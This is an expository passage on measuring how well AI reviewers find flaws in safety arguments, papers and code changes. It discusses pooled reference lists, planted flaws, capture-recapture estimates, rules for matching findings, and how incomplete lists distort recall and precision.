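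Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied this problem for decades. They can't read millions of documents to find every relevant one, so they pool the top results from many search engines and judge only those. A document outside the pool counts as irrelevant. In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998), Justin Zobel tested whether this was fair to search engines that hadn't contributed to the pool. He removed the documents that only one engine had contributed and rescored that engine as if it had never taken part. Comparisons between engines proved reliable, but many relevant documents were probably still missing from the pool, so measured recall was too high.

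In *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (2004), Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees discarded more and more of the relevance judgments and found that the usual measures held up poorly once many were missing. They proposed a measure that uses only judged documents, so a search engine isn't penalized for finding a document that nobody has judged.

Zobel's reassuring result may not carry over to code review, because those search pools drew on dozens of engines whose results overlapped heavily. Every model scored on AACR-Bench contributed to its pool, so the contributors' advantage can't be measured from the scores, but the published counts allow a rough estimate. At least 996 items were found by only one model and no human reviewer, an average of at least 166 for each of the six models. If a typical contributor matched 700 of the 1,505 items, including all 166 that only it found,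 its recall would be 46.5%. If it had stayed out of the pool, it would have matched 534 of 1,339 items, or 39.9%.

The real advantage is probably smaller than these 6.6 points, because a model that reviews the same code twice won't make all the same comments, but it could still change how models rank. When the models received no extra code for context, GPT-5.2's recall was 47.1%, only about four points above Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 42.9%. An outsider as good as GPT-5.2 could easily rank below Claude.

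Comparisons among the five contributors are fairer, although some may have supplied more of the list than others. Contributing to the list didn't guarantee a good score. GPT-5.2's recall fell to 3% when it ran inside Claude Code, one of the two programs that had generated comments for the pool, mainly because it made far fewer comments there.

The engineers' checking also covered only a small part of what the models could produce. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 47.1% and a precision of 7%, which implies that it made about 10,000 comments. The engineers had judged only 2,145 comments from all the models together. Unless GPT-5.2 repeated itself a great deal, nobody had judged most of the comments that were scored as wrong. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having experts judge each new system's unlisted findings and adding the valid ones to the list. They then have to rescore the earlier systems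 on the longer list.

### Planting flaws in an argument

An evaluator can also insert flaws deliberately. In the keypad case, for example, the evaluator could change the design review so that it describes an earlier version of the device and no longer supports the claim about the current markings. If the evaluator plants ten such flaws and an AI system finds eight, its recall on the planted flaws is 80%. This figure doesn't depend on experts having found every flaw, because the evaluator knows how many were planted.

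Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used this method on research papers from eight fields. Software first picked out passages that could be altered, such as equations, claims and descriptions of experiments. One language model then wrote flawed replacements, and another rejected any that looked like typing errors or weren't really errors. An AI reviewer got credit for finding a flaw only if it quoted the altered passage and the model that wrote the flaws judged that it had explained what was wrong.

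The best combination was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview, an open-source program from a University of Chicago laboratory. It found 71.6% of the planted flaws in a subset of 24 papers. Together, six models running in the same program found 83.3%, so one model may find a flaw that another misses.

The recall figure is reliable only to the extent that the flaws it counts are real errors. When the researchers checked 40 of them by hand, they judged 33 to be real errors, five ambiguous and two not errors. A perfect reviewer would ignore the last two and get a lower recall score as a result. Some of the flaws that all six models missed may also not be real errors.

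Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. The rest of the document still fits the original version, so an altered equation may contradict a result two pages later. An author who believes something false will usually write the whole paper to agree with it. The screening in this study probably made planted flaws even easier to find, because a change could be rejected if nothing later in the paper depended on it.

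Many natural flaws are also omissions. If a safety case never mentions that its tests can't detect timing errors, a reviewer has no altered sentence to quote. An evaluator can plant an omission by deleting text, but would need a different way to score whether a reviewer found it.

Nguyen and colleagues also caution that the language model that wrote the flaws may tend to produce errors that other language models easily notice. If so, high recall would not show that a system can find the errors that worry human experts.

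Some planted flaws were harder to catch than others. GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview caught 85% of the flaws in experimental design and analysis but only 47% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a reversed sign. The study didn't compare planted flaws with natural ones of the same type, so we don't know whether planted flaws are easier to catch, or by how much.

The method also penalises systems that report only the most important problems. Reviewer3, a commercial system, reported only 26.5% of the flaws, but it lists just a handful of problems per paper and may have left out minor errors it detected, such as a wrong subscript. Evaluators of safety arguments could avoid this by planting only flaws serious enough to change the conclusion.

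Planting flaws in a paper doesn't remove the need to judge unlisted findings. If an AI system criticises a passage that nobody altered, it may have found an error by the original author or raised a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell which without experts, so they measured recall but not precision. Also running the system on the unaltered paper would help to show which comments the planted flaws prompted, but not whether the other comments were right.

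### Estimating how many objections nobody found

*Capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many natural flaws remain undiscovered, which pooling and planting can't show. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If a third of the next catch has marks, they infer that the first catch was about a third of all the fish.

Two panels of reviewers can take the place of the two catches. Suppose an argument has *N* valid objections. The first panel finds *n*₁ of them, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* objections appear on both lists. The first panel has found a share *n*₁/*N* of all the objections. If the second panel is no more likely to find an objection that the first panel found than one it missed, the first panel's share of the second list should be about the same:

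*m*/*n*₂ ≈ *n*₁/*N*.

Rearranging gives the estimate

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose the panels find 20 and 15 objections, with 10 in common. The first panel found 10 of the second panel's 15, or two-thirds, so its 20 objections should be about two-thirds of the total. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the panels found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different objections, which leaves about five that neither found.

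This estimate is too low if the panels share blind spots. Suppose there are 60 valid objections, but 30 of them require knowledge of radio interference that nobody on either panel has. The panels can then find only the other 30. If they find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, the formula still gives a total of 30, which implies five undiscovered objections when there are actually 35.

The estimate can be too low even if each panel has some chance of finding every objection. Suppose there are 20 obvious objections and 20 subtle ones, and each panel, working separately, has an 80% chance of finding any obvious one and a 20% chance of finding any subtle one. On average, each panel finds 16 obvious and 4 subtle objections, 20 in total. The expected overlap is 20 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 13.6, so the formula gives 20 × 20 / 13.6, or about 29, instead of the true 40. Both panels tend to find the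 obvious objections, and the large overlap makes their search look more complete than it was.

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the panels' average chances of finding an objection, and *c* is the covariance between their chances across all the objections, the estimate is approximately

*N* × *p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁*p*₂ + *c*).

When *c* is positive, meaning that the same objections are easy for both panels to find, the estimate is below *N*. This is likely when the panels are two copies of one language model, two models trained on similar text, or two engineers who trained on the same standards.

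The estimate is instead too high when panels specialise in different things, because *c* is then negative. The code review list seems to be an example. The six models made 1,145 valid comments, which included only 31 of the 391 human comments. The formula therefore gives 391 × 1,145 / 31, or about 14,400 valid comments on 200 code changes. That is 72 for each change, of which people and models together had found between seven and eight. It is more likely that the overlap was small because the programmers and the models were looking for different kinds of problem. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that human and AI reviewers of research papers often commented on different paragraphs.

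The estimate also depends on the earlier judgments about each finding. In the example with 30 objections, if the evaluator fails to match two of the ten shared objections, *m* falls to eight and the estimate rises to 37.5. If five of the objections found only by the first panel are invalid, *n*₁ falls to 15 and the estimate drops to 22.5. With lists this short, chance alone could easily cause errors of that size.

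Capture-recapture is therefore most useful for warning that a list is incomplete. If two panels with similar backgrounds share few valid objections, many more probably remain to be found, since similar panels would normally overlap more than chance predicts. A large overlap is harder to interpret, because it could come from a thorough search or from shared blind spots. Evaluators can make shared blind spots less likely by choosing panels with different training and keeping them apart until both have finished their lists.

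## Deciding when two objections are the same

Recall, precision and capture-recapture estimates all depend on someone deciding which differently worded objections make the same point. Usability researchers faced this problem long before language models, when they tested methods for predicting usability problems by matching the predictions against problems that real users had. Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson, in *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports*, found that the matching procedures then in use lacked rigour or generality. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, observed that matching partly determines how much evaluators appear to overlap, but that few researchers had paid attention to it.

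### Splitting the output into findings

An AI system may put several objections into one sentence. Suppose it writes about the drone battery: "The monitor may be inaccurate, because nobody has recalibrated it since the last battery change, and cold weather will make the error worse." One judge might count this as one objection, and another might count it as two, one about calibration and one about cold. If the expert listed only the calibration problem, precision is 100% for the first judge and 50% for the second.

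The expert's list also needs to be split into single objections. If one item reads "the monitor may be inaccurate or fail completely", an AI system that mentions only inaccuracy matches half of it, because the expert put two objections on one line.

Evaluators often give this job to a language model. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 divide human and AI reviews of research papers into separate concerns. GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 for human reviews, which matters for the scores discussed below.

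### What two findings must share

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals, divides an objection into three parts. The target is the part of the document the reviewer criticises, the criticism is what the reviewer thinks is wrong with it, and the evidence is what the reviewer cites in support.

Suppose an expert objects that the drone's endurance test used a brand-new battery, and cites the test log. If an AI system objects to the same test because it took place indoors, the study does not count a match, since the target is the same but the criticism is different. The study does count a match if the AI system objects to the new battery but cites a purchase record, because only the evidence differs.

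The choice of rule has a large effect on the score. Three AI reviewers together addressed the same target as 83.0% of the human reviewers' objections, but made the same criticism in only 46.3% of cases. With safety arguments, a rule that counted a shared target as a match would give even higher scores. Gohar and Lutz gave ChatGPT one claim at a time, so everything it wrote about a claim had the same target as every expert defeater for that claim.

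### Four ways to match

Human coders can compare meanings, as Gohar and Lutz did when they coded each comparison as a complete, partial or absent match. But coders need to know the field. For example, "the battery's voltage may sag on a cold day" and "the battery's internal resistance rises at low temperature" describe the same problem, because the higher resistance makes the voltage sag. A coder who doesn't know this would probably count them as different objections.

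**Word overlap.** Software can compare objections by counting the words or phrases they share. This may treat opposites as the same, such as a damaged and an undamaged beam loop, and fail to match objections that differ only in wording. For example, "The battery monitor may read too high" and "the gauge could overstate the remaining charge" make the same point but share only the word "the".

Some programs combine shared words with location. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a scoring rule for errors planted in documents. A finding gets three points for citing the right line, or one for a line within five of it. It gets up to four more for sharing keywords with the description of the error, and one for naming the right type of error. Two points make a match, so a finding that cites the right line counts even if it describes a different problem. The paper acknowledges this,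 and nobody checked the matches by hand.

**Embedding similarity** represents each objection as a vector, like those behind the GPT-4 Turbo study's cosine similarity scores, and the evaluator chooses how close two vectors must be to count as a match. This handles synonyms better than counting words, but it can fail when the connection depends on reasoning. For example, "the battery has been through 500 charging cycles" and "the drone may not fly for as long as it did when new" are the same objection to anyone who knows that batteries wear out, but their vectors may be too far apart to match.

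**A language model as judge.** A language model can read two findings and judge whether they make the same point, but it may match findings that only share a subject. For example, "The endurance test used a lighter load than the mission will" is an objection to the evidence, and the remedy is another test. "The mission's load may exceed the drone's rated limit" describes a possible fault in the plan, and the remedy is a lighter load. A judge could easily match these two because both are about heavy loads.

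### Checking automatic matching against people

The best comparison of these measures comes from code review. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 review tasks in which programmers discuss and revise a change over several rounds. Before choosing a scoring method, they asked four senior developers which known defects language models had identified in a random 10% of the models' comments. They then measured how well each automatic method agreed with the developers, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

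| Method | Agreement with developers |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 (word overlap) | 0.27 |
| Language model rates the comment's quality | 0.55–0.60 |
| Language model decides whether the comment found a given defect | 0.67–0.73 |

The ranges cover three judge models. All three did better when answering a yes-or-no question about a particular defect than when giving a general quality score. This is unsurprising, since a well-written comment can address the wrong defect.

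*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* tested embeddings, which MCR-Bench did not. It used 164 pairs of objections labelled with the help of scientists' comments. Two embedding models agreed with the labels on 77% and 80% of the pairs, and six language models on 89% to 93%. Answering "different" every time would have scored 57%. The researchers chose the embedding thresholds using these same pairs, so the embedding models would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

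Language models can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), three experts and three language models judged which known problems each of 100 code reviews had identified. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.87 for every pair of judges, including pairs of one expert and one model.

*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 104 papers published from 2015 to 2025 and found that most benchmarks with a language model as judge do not report how its scores correlate with those of human experts. Readers therefore can't tell whether a high score reflects good reviewing or the judge's own preferences. Khan and colleagues also warn that a judge may favour a model related to it. This could affect even a judge that agrees well with people overall. For example, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5.2 Pro to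 judge a set of models that included GPT-5.2.

### How small error rates distort recall

A judge can agree with people on 93% of pairs and still give a misleading recall figure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 as the judge for its main results. Among the 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 true matches (87.1%) and wrongly marked three of the 94 non-matching pairs as matches (3.2%).

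Suppose an AI system produces 20 findings, the expert's list has 20 defeaters, and ten of the findings each reproduce a different defeater. Only ten of the 400 possible pairs are true matches. With these error rates, the judge would recognise about nine of them, but it would also wrongly match about 12 of the other 390 pairs. If its errors fell at random, about 14 of the 20 defeaters would get at least one match, so measured recall would be about 70% when true recall was 50%.

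The study corrects for such errors with a formula from medical testing. If the judge calls a share *p* of all pairs the same, recognises a share *s* of true matches and wrongly joins a share *f* of different pairs, the true share of matching pairs is estimated as

(*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, *p* is about 5.3%, so the estimate is (0.053 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032), or 2.5%, which is the correct ten pairs out of 400. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which matches are wrong. It also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all pairs, but *f* may well be lower for pairs that have nothing in common. The value of *f* used here is also based on only three mistakes.

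A judge can also wrongly reject true matches. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a language model judged whether findings matched known security flaws. It agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings, and the other two were true matches that it had rejected. The researchers then checked every match the judge had accepted in the study and found one mistake. They did not check every rejected finding, so the study's scores are more likely to be too low than too high.

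### Vague findings

A vague finding can match more of an expert's defeaters than a precise one. Suppose four of the expert's 20 defeaters concern the battery monitor: it drifts in the cold, its settings are for another type of battery, it lags when the motors draw heavy current, and its display freezes after a restart. An AI system that writes only "the sensor may be wrong" could match all four, for a recall of 20%. A system that identifies the drift in cold weather matches one, for a recall of 5%, though its finding is far more useful to an engineer.

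Some evaluators tell the judge to reject such matches. *Review Arcade* (2026) rules out matching a "vague generic criticism" to a specific technical flaw, and *Beyond Rating* (2026) rules out matching loosely related topics. An evaluator can also let each finding match only one item, which would reduce the vague finding's recall to 5%.

A judge may not follow its instructions, so evaluators should also measure how much credit generic objections receive. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), a study of AI feedback on photographs, has a suitable design. Models wrote critiques with the right photograph, someone else's photograph or no photograph, and the researchers scored all three sets against the same human critiques. For safety arguments, an evaluator could have an AI system review the wrong assurance case and score its objections against the list for the right one. The result would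 show how much recall a system can get without reading the argument.

Listing more objections also raises recall. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others. Fichtl and colleagues then limited each review to the number of weaknesses an average human reviewer listed for that paper, and averaged recall over every possible selection of that size. If an AI system listed 36 weaknesses and the limit was 11, a human concern that only one of the 36 matched would count as 11/36 of a hit. With this limit, GPT-5 did about as well as a human reviewer.

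### Partial matches

Suppose two AI systems each review an argument for which the expert listed ten defeaters. System A fully matches five, partly matches one and misses four. System B fully matches three, partly matches six and misses one.

| How partial matches count | System A's recall | System B's recall |
|---|---|---|
| As misses | 50% | 30% |
| As half a hit | 55% | 60% |
| As hits | 60% | 90% |

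System A ranks first if partial matches count as misses, and System B ranks first under the other two rules. If a partial match is worth *w*, the systems tie when 5 + *w* = 3 + 6*w*, which gives *w* = 0.4, and B ranks first at any higher value.

Researchers disagree about how much credit a partial match should get. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), a study of code review, counts a partial match as half a hit. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), a test of systems that search documents and then write an answer, calculates scores both with half credit and with no credit, and gives no credit in its main score. So does *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025).

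The stricter rule makes sense if the AI system is meant to replace an expert's search, because a partial match may omit the detail that shows what to fix. If an engineer will follow up every suggestion, a hint may be enough, so half credit is easier to defend. If evaluators publish the numbers of full and partial matches, readers can give partial matches whatever credit suits their purpose.

### Merging duplicates

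Repeated findings don't change recall, but they can inflate precision. Suppose an AI system reports ten findings, of which four restate the same listed defeater and six match none on the list. Precision is four out of ten, or 40%. If the evaluator merges the four into one before scoring, precision is one out of seven, or 14%.

*Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) grouped descriptions of usability problems when their embeddings were sufficiently similar, then used a language model to summarise each group. The researchers accepted that some groups might be wrong because they assumed the summary would still include each problem's key points. That is reasonable for advice to a designer, but in scoring, merging two different objections removes one from the count.

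Grouping can also form chains. "Ice may block the airspeed sensor" resembles "ice may build up on the propellers", which resembles "the propellers may be damaged". If the software joins every similar pair, all three end up in one group, although the first and last are unrelated.

*SWE-PRBench* (2026), a code review benchmark, instead pairs each AI comment with at most one human comment, so repetition earns no extra credit. This can be unfair when the expert's list is less detailed than the AI system's output. If the expert wrote only "the monitor may be inaccurate" and the AI system described four distinct causes, three of its findings would go unmatched.

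### The study of agent instruction files

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, used a strict matching rule and got very low scores. They studied files, such as AGENTS.md, that tell AI coding agents how to behave in a software project. Like safety arguments, these files are written in prose, and no automatic test can show whether an edit to either is sound.

The researchers collected concerns people had raised about proposed changes to such files. Two coders checked each concern against the project, the discussion and what the author did next. Three AI review tools with access to the full project then examined 446 of the proposed changes. Two human judges compared the tools' reviews with the 1,912 validated concerns for these changes. They accepted a match only if they could quote a continuous passage from the AI review that raised the same concern in the same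 direction.

OpenCode, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, recovered 75 concerns (3.9%). Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered 62 (3.2%), and Codex with GPT-5.5 recovered 25 (1.3%).

The matching rule probably explains only a small part of this. It allowed different wording and a different proposed fix. A second, stricter round of judging lowered the scores only slightly, to 3.5%, 2.9% and 1.2%. Yang and colleagues didn't report scores under a looser rule, but the study of Nature-family papers gives a rough idea of its possible effect. In that study, a single AI reviewer matched the target of 64.2% of a human reviewer's objections and the criticism in 27.1%, a ratio of about 2.4. The same ratio would raise OpenCode's score to about 9%. The true ratio for instruction files could be quite different, but it would have to be about 13 for OpenCode to match half of the concerns.

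There is also direct evidence that some misses were real. For example, 32% of Codex's reviews were single-sentence dismissals under 600 characters, which no reasonable rule could match to a specific concern. In another case, a human reviewer objected that a file referred to a folder that didn't exist, while OpenCode praised the folder structure. The missed concerns were not mostly trivial, either. Authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed and whose outcome was known, compared with 55% of those the tools caught. The 71% figure is partly a product of the method, because the coders had treated an author's action as a sign that a concern was valid.

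Yang and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the low scores reflect a limit set by the task. Each tool reviewed each change once, and the three tools found largely different concerns. Together they recovered 132, not far below the 162 they would have recovered with no overlap. More runs or more tools might therefore have found many more.

A reasonable review can also miss a listed concern. The largest group of concerns, 648 of the 1,912, was about missing content, and a tool could suggest several sensible additions without naming the one a maintainer wanted. Yang and colleagues note that valid concerns outside the list earned no credit, so the tools may have been more useful than their scores suggest.

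### What a published rule should specify

Fichtl and colleagues published a fairly complete rule. Two concerns match only if they make the same specific point, rather than just sharing a vague theme, and have the same polarity, so praise can't match criticism. One concern may match several others. The judge must reject doubtful matches and justify each decision in a sentence.

A rule for matching defeaters should state:

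- how the evaluator divided both the AI system's output and the expert's list into single findings;
- whether two findings must share a target, a criticism, a direction and supporting evidence, and how specific they must be;
- what counts as a partial match and how much credit it earns;
- whether one finding can match several items, and how duplicates affect precision;
- who or what judged the matches, whether the judge knew which system had written each finding, and what happened in doubtful cases;
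- how often the judge wrongly joined or separated pairs that people had labelled, measured on pairs that nobody had used to tune it.

Two careful evaluators could satisfy all of this and still choose different matching rules. In usability testing, Hornbæk proposed treating matching as a way of making sense of problems, without assuming that one correct matching exists. An evaluator who takes this view can score each system's output under both a strict rule and a lenient one, and rank one system above another only if it scores higher under both.

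## What recall and precision show when the list is incomplete

Even if an evaluator matches findings perfectly, recall and precision only measure how well the AI system's output agrees with the expert's list. An engineer wants to know how many of the argument's real weaknesses the system found and how much of its output is worth reading. When the list is incomplete, the scores can differ so much from those answers that the worse of two systems scores higher.

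### Scores against the list and against all valid findings

Let *V* be the set of all valid findings about an argument, including those that nobody has thought of yet. Let *R* be the reference list and *O* the AI system's output. Vertical bars stand for the number of findings in a set, and *O* ∩ *R* is the set of findings that the output and the list share. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the evaluator has merged duplicates and that each finding matches at most one item. Then:

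- recall against the list = |*O* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|
- precision against the list = |*O* ∩ *R*| / |*O*|
- true recall = |*O* ∩ *V*| / |*V*|
- true precision = |*O* ∩ *V*| / |*O*|

The first two require only the list and the output. True precision also requires someone to judge the unlisted findings. True recall requires those judgments and the size of *V*, which nobody can count directly.

### The range of true precision

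Suppose the list contains no errors. If a share *p* of the output matches the list, all of that share is valid. The other findings, a share of 1 − *p*, are unlisted. If a share *v* of these is valid, they contribute (1 − *p*)*v*, so

true precision = *p* + (1 − *p*)*v*.

True precision equals *p* if no unlisted finding is valid (*v* = 0) and 100% if all of them are (*v* = 1). Precision against the list is therefore the lowest value true precision can take. A system that scores 33% could have a true precision anywhere from 33% to 100%.

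Errors in the list lower both ends of this range. If a share *e* of the matched findings repeats the expert's mistakes, true precision is *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*v*. This lies between *p*(1 − *e*) and 1 − *pe*.

*Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) explains that search engine researchers can report a similar range when nobody has judged some of the documents. They can also leave those documents out of the score, because search judges record which documents are irrelevant as well as which are relevant. This doesn't work with an expert's list, which contains only objections. Removing the unlisted findings would leave only matches and give every system a precision of 100%.

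An evaluator can narrow the range by identifying findings that are plainly wrong. The code review benchmark *SWE-PRBench* sorts AI comments into "confirmed", "plausible" and "fabricated". A plausible comment is factually correct and reasonable but matches no human comment, while a fabricated one might describe a bug that doesn't exist. If a share *f* of the output is fabricated, true precision lies between *p* and 1 − *f*.

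The range matters when systems differ in how much they write. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares the OpenCodeReview code review program with Claude Code, using a list of 1,505 comments. With two of the models tested, Claude Code had a recall of 23–29% and a precision of 7–8%, while OpenCodeReview had a recall of 12–20% and a precision of 25–38%. The paper treats low precision as a sign of false positives.

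If *v* were the same for both programs, OpenCodeReview would also have the higher true precision. But if none of OpenCodeReview's unlisted comments were valid, Claude Code would overtake it once somewhere between a fifth and a third of Claude Code's unlisted comments were valid. The published precision figures can't confirm the ranking, but it may well be right, because OpenCodeReview includes a step that removes comments the code directly contradicts, which should raise its *v*.

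### Two systems that change places

Suppose there are 40 valid objections to a safety argument, and the experts listed 20 of them. System A produces 20 findings, of which 16 match the list and 4 are invalid. System B produces 30 findings, of which 10 match the list, 15 are valid but unlisted, and 5 are invalid.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall against the list | 16/20 = 0.80 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
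| Precision against the list | 16/20 = 0.80 | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| True recall | 16/40 = 0.40 | 25/40 = 0.63 |
| True precision | 16/20 = 0.80 | 25/30 = 0.83 |

System A scores much higher when the systems are measured against the list, but System B scores higher when they are measured against all valid findings. The formula for true precision gives the same results. For System A, *v* is 0, so its true precision stays at 0.80. For System B, *v* is 15/20, so its true precision is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.83.

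System B's lead in true precision is fragile. If experts rejected one more of its findings, 24 of its 30 findings would be valid, and the systems would tie at 0.80. Its lead in true recall is much safer, because it would still have more valid findings than System A even if only seven of its 20 unlisted findings were valid.

The evaluator needs the total of 40 valid objections to calculate each system's true recall, but not to tell which system's is higher. Both recalls have the same denominator, |*V*|, so the system with more valid findings has the higher recall. To count the valid findings, experts would have to judge only the 24 unlisted ones, four from System A and 20 from System B.

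The imbalance between four and 20 is a reason for caution. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of a project that tested search engines on COVID-19 research, concludes that most comparisons are stable when the systems return similar numbers of unjudged documents. When the numbers are uneven, it recommends using measures that tolerate missing judgments or requiring a larger difference in scores before ranking one system above another.

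### When recall against the list estimates true recall

Let *q* be the share of all valid objections that the experts listed. Suppose the AI system finds a share *r*₁ of the listed objections and a share *r*₂ of the valid objections that are missing from the list. Its true recall is *qr*₁ + (1 − *q*)*r*₂. Recall against the list is just *r*₁, so it exceeds true recall by

(1 − *q*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂).

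This difference is zero if the list is complete or if the system finds listed and unlisted objections at the same rate. Recall is too high if the listed objections are easier for the AI to find than the unlisted ones, and too low if they are harder. In the example, System A found 80% of the listed objections and none of the unlisted ones, so its recall is 40 percentage points too high. System B found 50% of the listed objections and 75% of the unlisted ones, so its recall is 12.5 points too low.

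Machine learning researchers study a similar problem under the name *positive-unlabelled learning*. For example, biologists may know that certain proteins have a particular function, but a failed experiment doesn't prove that another protein lacks it. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) show in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that one can estimate recall directly from known positives if they are a random sample of all positives and contain no mistakes. Estimating precision also requires knowing the share of positives among the unlabelled items. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, reaches the same conclusion.

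For safety arguments, recall on an incomplete list estimates recall on all valid objections only if the list resembles a random draw from them. Even then, a short list gives a rough estimate. If an AI system finds 10 of 20 randomly chosen objections, its true recall could easily be from about 30% to 70%.

Experts don't choose their objections at random. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out that people may label examples because they are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. An objection that is obvious to an expert is often obvious to a language model too, since both have read about the same accidents and common failures. In that case, recall against the experts' list is higher than recall against all valid objections would be.

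Recall also depends on which objections the experts write down. In Fichtl and colleagues' study of research paper reviews, GPT-5 covered 46% of the human concerns classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended and 12% of the minor ones. If one expert records every small doubt and another records only serious ones, the same AI output will probably score higher against the second expert's list.

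Recall against a list of human concerns can also understate how many valid points AI reviewers find. Yang and colleagues classified the comments that human and AI reviewers made on instruction files for coding agents. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of the human comments and 5.4% of the AI comments, while structure and formatting accounted for 2.8% and 19.0%. A list of human concerns about such files will therefore contain few of the points that AI reviewers tend to raise, though many of the valid points it leaves out will be minor.

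An evaluator might try to avoid the problem by estimating |*V*| with capture-recapture, treating the list and the AI output as the two samples. This gives 20 × 20 / 16 = 25 valid objections for System A and 20 × 30 / 10 = 60 for System B. The true number is 40. System A's estimate is too low because it found only objections that the experts also found. System B's is too high partly because five of its findings are invalid.

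Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe a similar error in ecology, where mistakes in genetic testing create "ghost" animals that biologists count once and never catch again. Capture-recapture also can't be used to estimate precision here. True precision equals true recall × |*V*| / |*O*|. If the evaluator substitutes recall against the list and the capture-recapture estimate of |*V*|, the terms cancel and the result is 100% for any system, because the method assumes that every AI finding is valid, which is what the evaluator wanted to find out.

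### "False alarms" in computer architecture reviews

Studies of AI review often call an unlisted finding a false positive or a false alarm before anyone has judged it. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) uses the term "false alarm" in a study of 20 of Wu's own computer architecture submissions, drawn from 12 projects. For each paper, a program selected ten AI reviewers from a pool of 200 invented personas, each with its own speciality and reviewing style. Each reviewer wrote five to ten comments. For the main results, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the comments and compared them with the papers' original reviews.

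Wu treated the human reviews as the ground truth. A human comment was a hit if at least one AI comment matched it, and an AI comment was a false alarm if it matched no human comment. Recall averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.57 to 1.00 across the papers. Mean precision was between 0.63 and 0.69 for the three Claude models Wu tried as reviewers. With Opus 4.7, the program produced an average of 94 comments per paper, of which 29 were false alarms.

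The recall figure depends on a lenient matching rule. The judge rated the similarity of each pair of comments from 0 to 1. A score of 0.65 or more meant the same concern, and a score from 0.35 up to 0.65 meant a partial match, but both counted fully as hits. The median score among the hits was 0.65 and the lower quartile was 0.55, so roughly a quarter to a half of the hits were only partial matches. Across all 20 papers, the AI reviewers hit 576 of 687 human comments, or 84%. Counting only full matches would reduce this to between about 42% and 63%.

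Nobody judged the false alarms on their merits. Wu first concludes that the AI reviewers raise many "non-issues", but later says that many of the false alarms may be valid concerns the human reviewers didn't record. The later interpretation is more careful, because the data are consistent with both. If all the human comments were correct, true precision was between about 69% and 100%.

This uncertainty affects what practical advice the study can support. Using ten AI reviewers instead of four raised mean recall from 0.72 to 0.85, but it also raised the number of comments per paper from 38 to 94 and false alarms from 9 to 29. An author who reads the 20 additional unmatched comments might waste an hour or discover several problems that the reviewers overlooked. Wu knew the papers well and could have judged a sample of these comments, though an author is not a neutral judge of criticism of their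 own work.

The precision figure also counts repeated comments. On average, 65 AI comments per paper matched a human comment, but they covered only about 29 different ones. Software that grouped similar comments reduced the 94 AI comments per paper to 29 groups on average, so there were probably many fewer separate unlisted concerns than false alarms.

### How severity weights change the ranking

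Wu also calculated a severity-weighted recall, in which a major human concern counts three times as much as a minor one and a moderate concern twice as much. If *w* is the weight of each concern, the score is

severity-weighted recall = (sum of *w* over the concerns found) / (sum of *w* over all listed concerns).

Mean weighted recall was 0.88, slightly above the unweighted 0.85, because the AI reviewers found 139 of the 145 major concerns (96%), compared with 86% of the moderate ones and 41% of the minor ones. Without the minor concerns, overall recall would have been about 89% instead of 84%.

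Weights can also put System A back in front of System B. Suppose that ten of the 40 valid objections are serious enough to overturn the argument's conclusion, and that the experts listed all ten. System A found all ten and six minor objections. System B found two of the serious objections and 23 minor ones. If a serious objection has weight *w* and a minor one has weight 1, the systems' weighted totals are

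- System A: 10*w* + 6
- System B: 2*w* + 23

The two systems tie when *w*, the weight of a serious objection relative to a minor one, is 17/8, or about 2.1. System B wins by 27 to 26 when *w* is 2, and System A wins by 36 to 29 when *w* is 3. Both weights sound reasonable, and the data don't show which is right.

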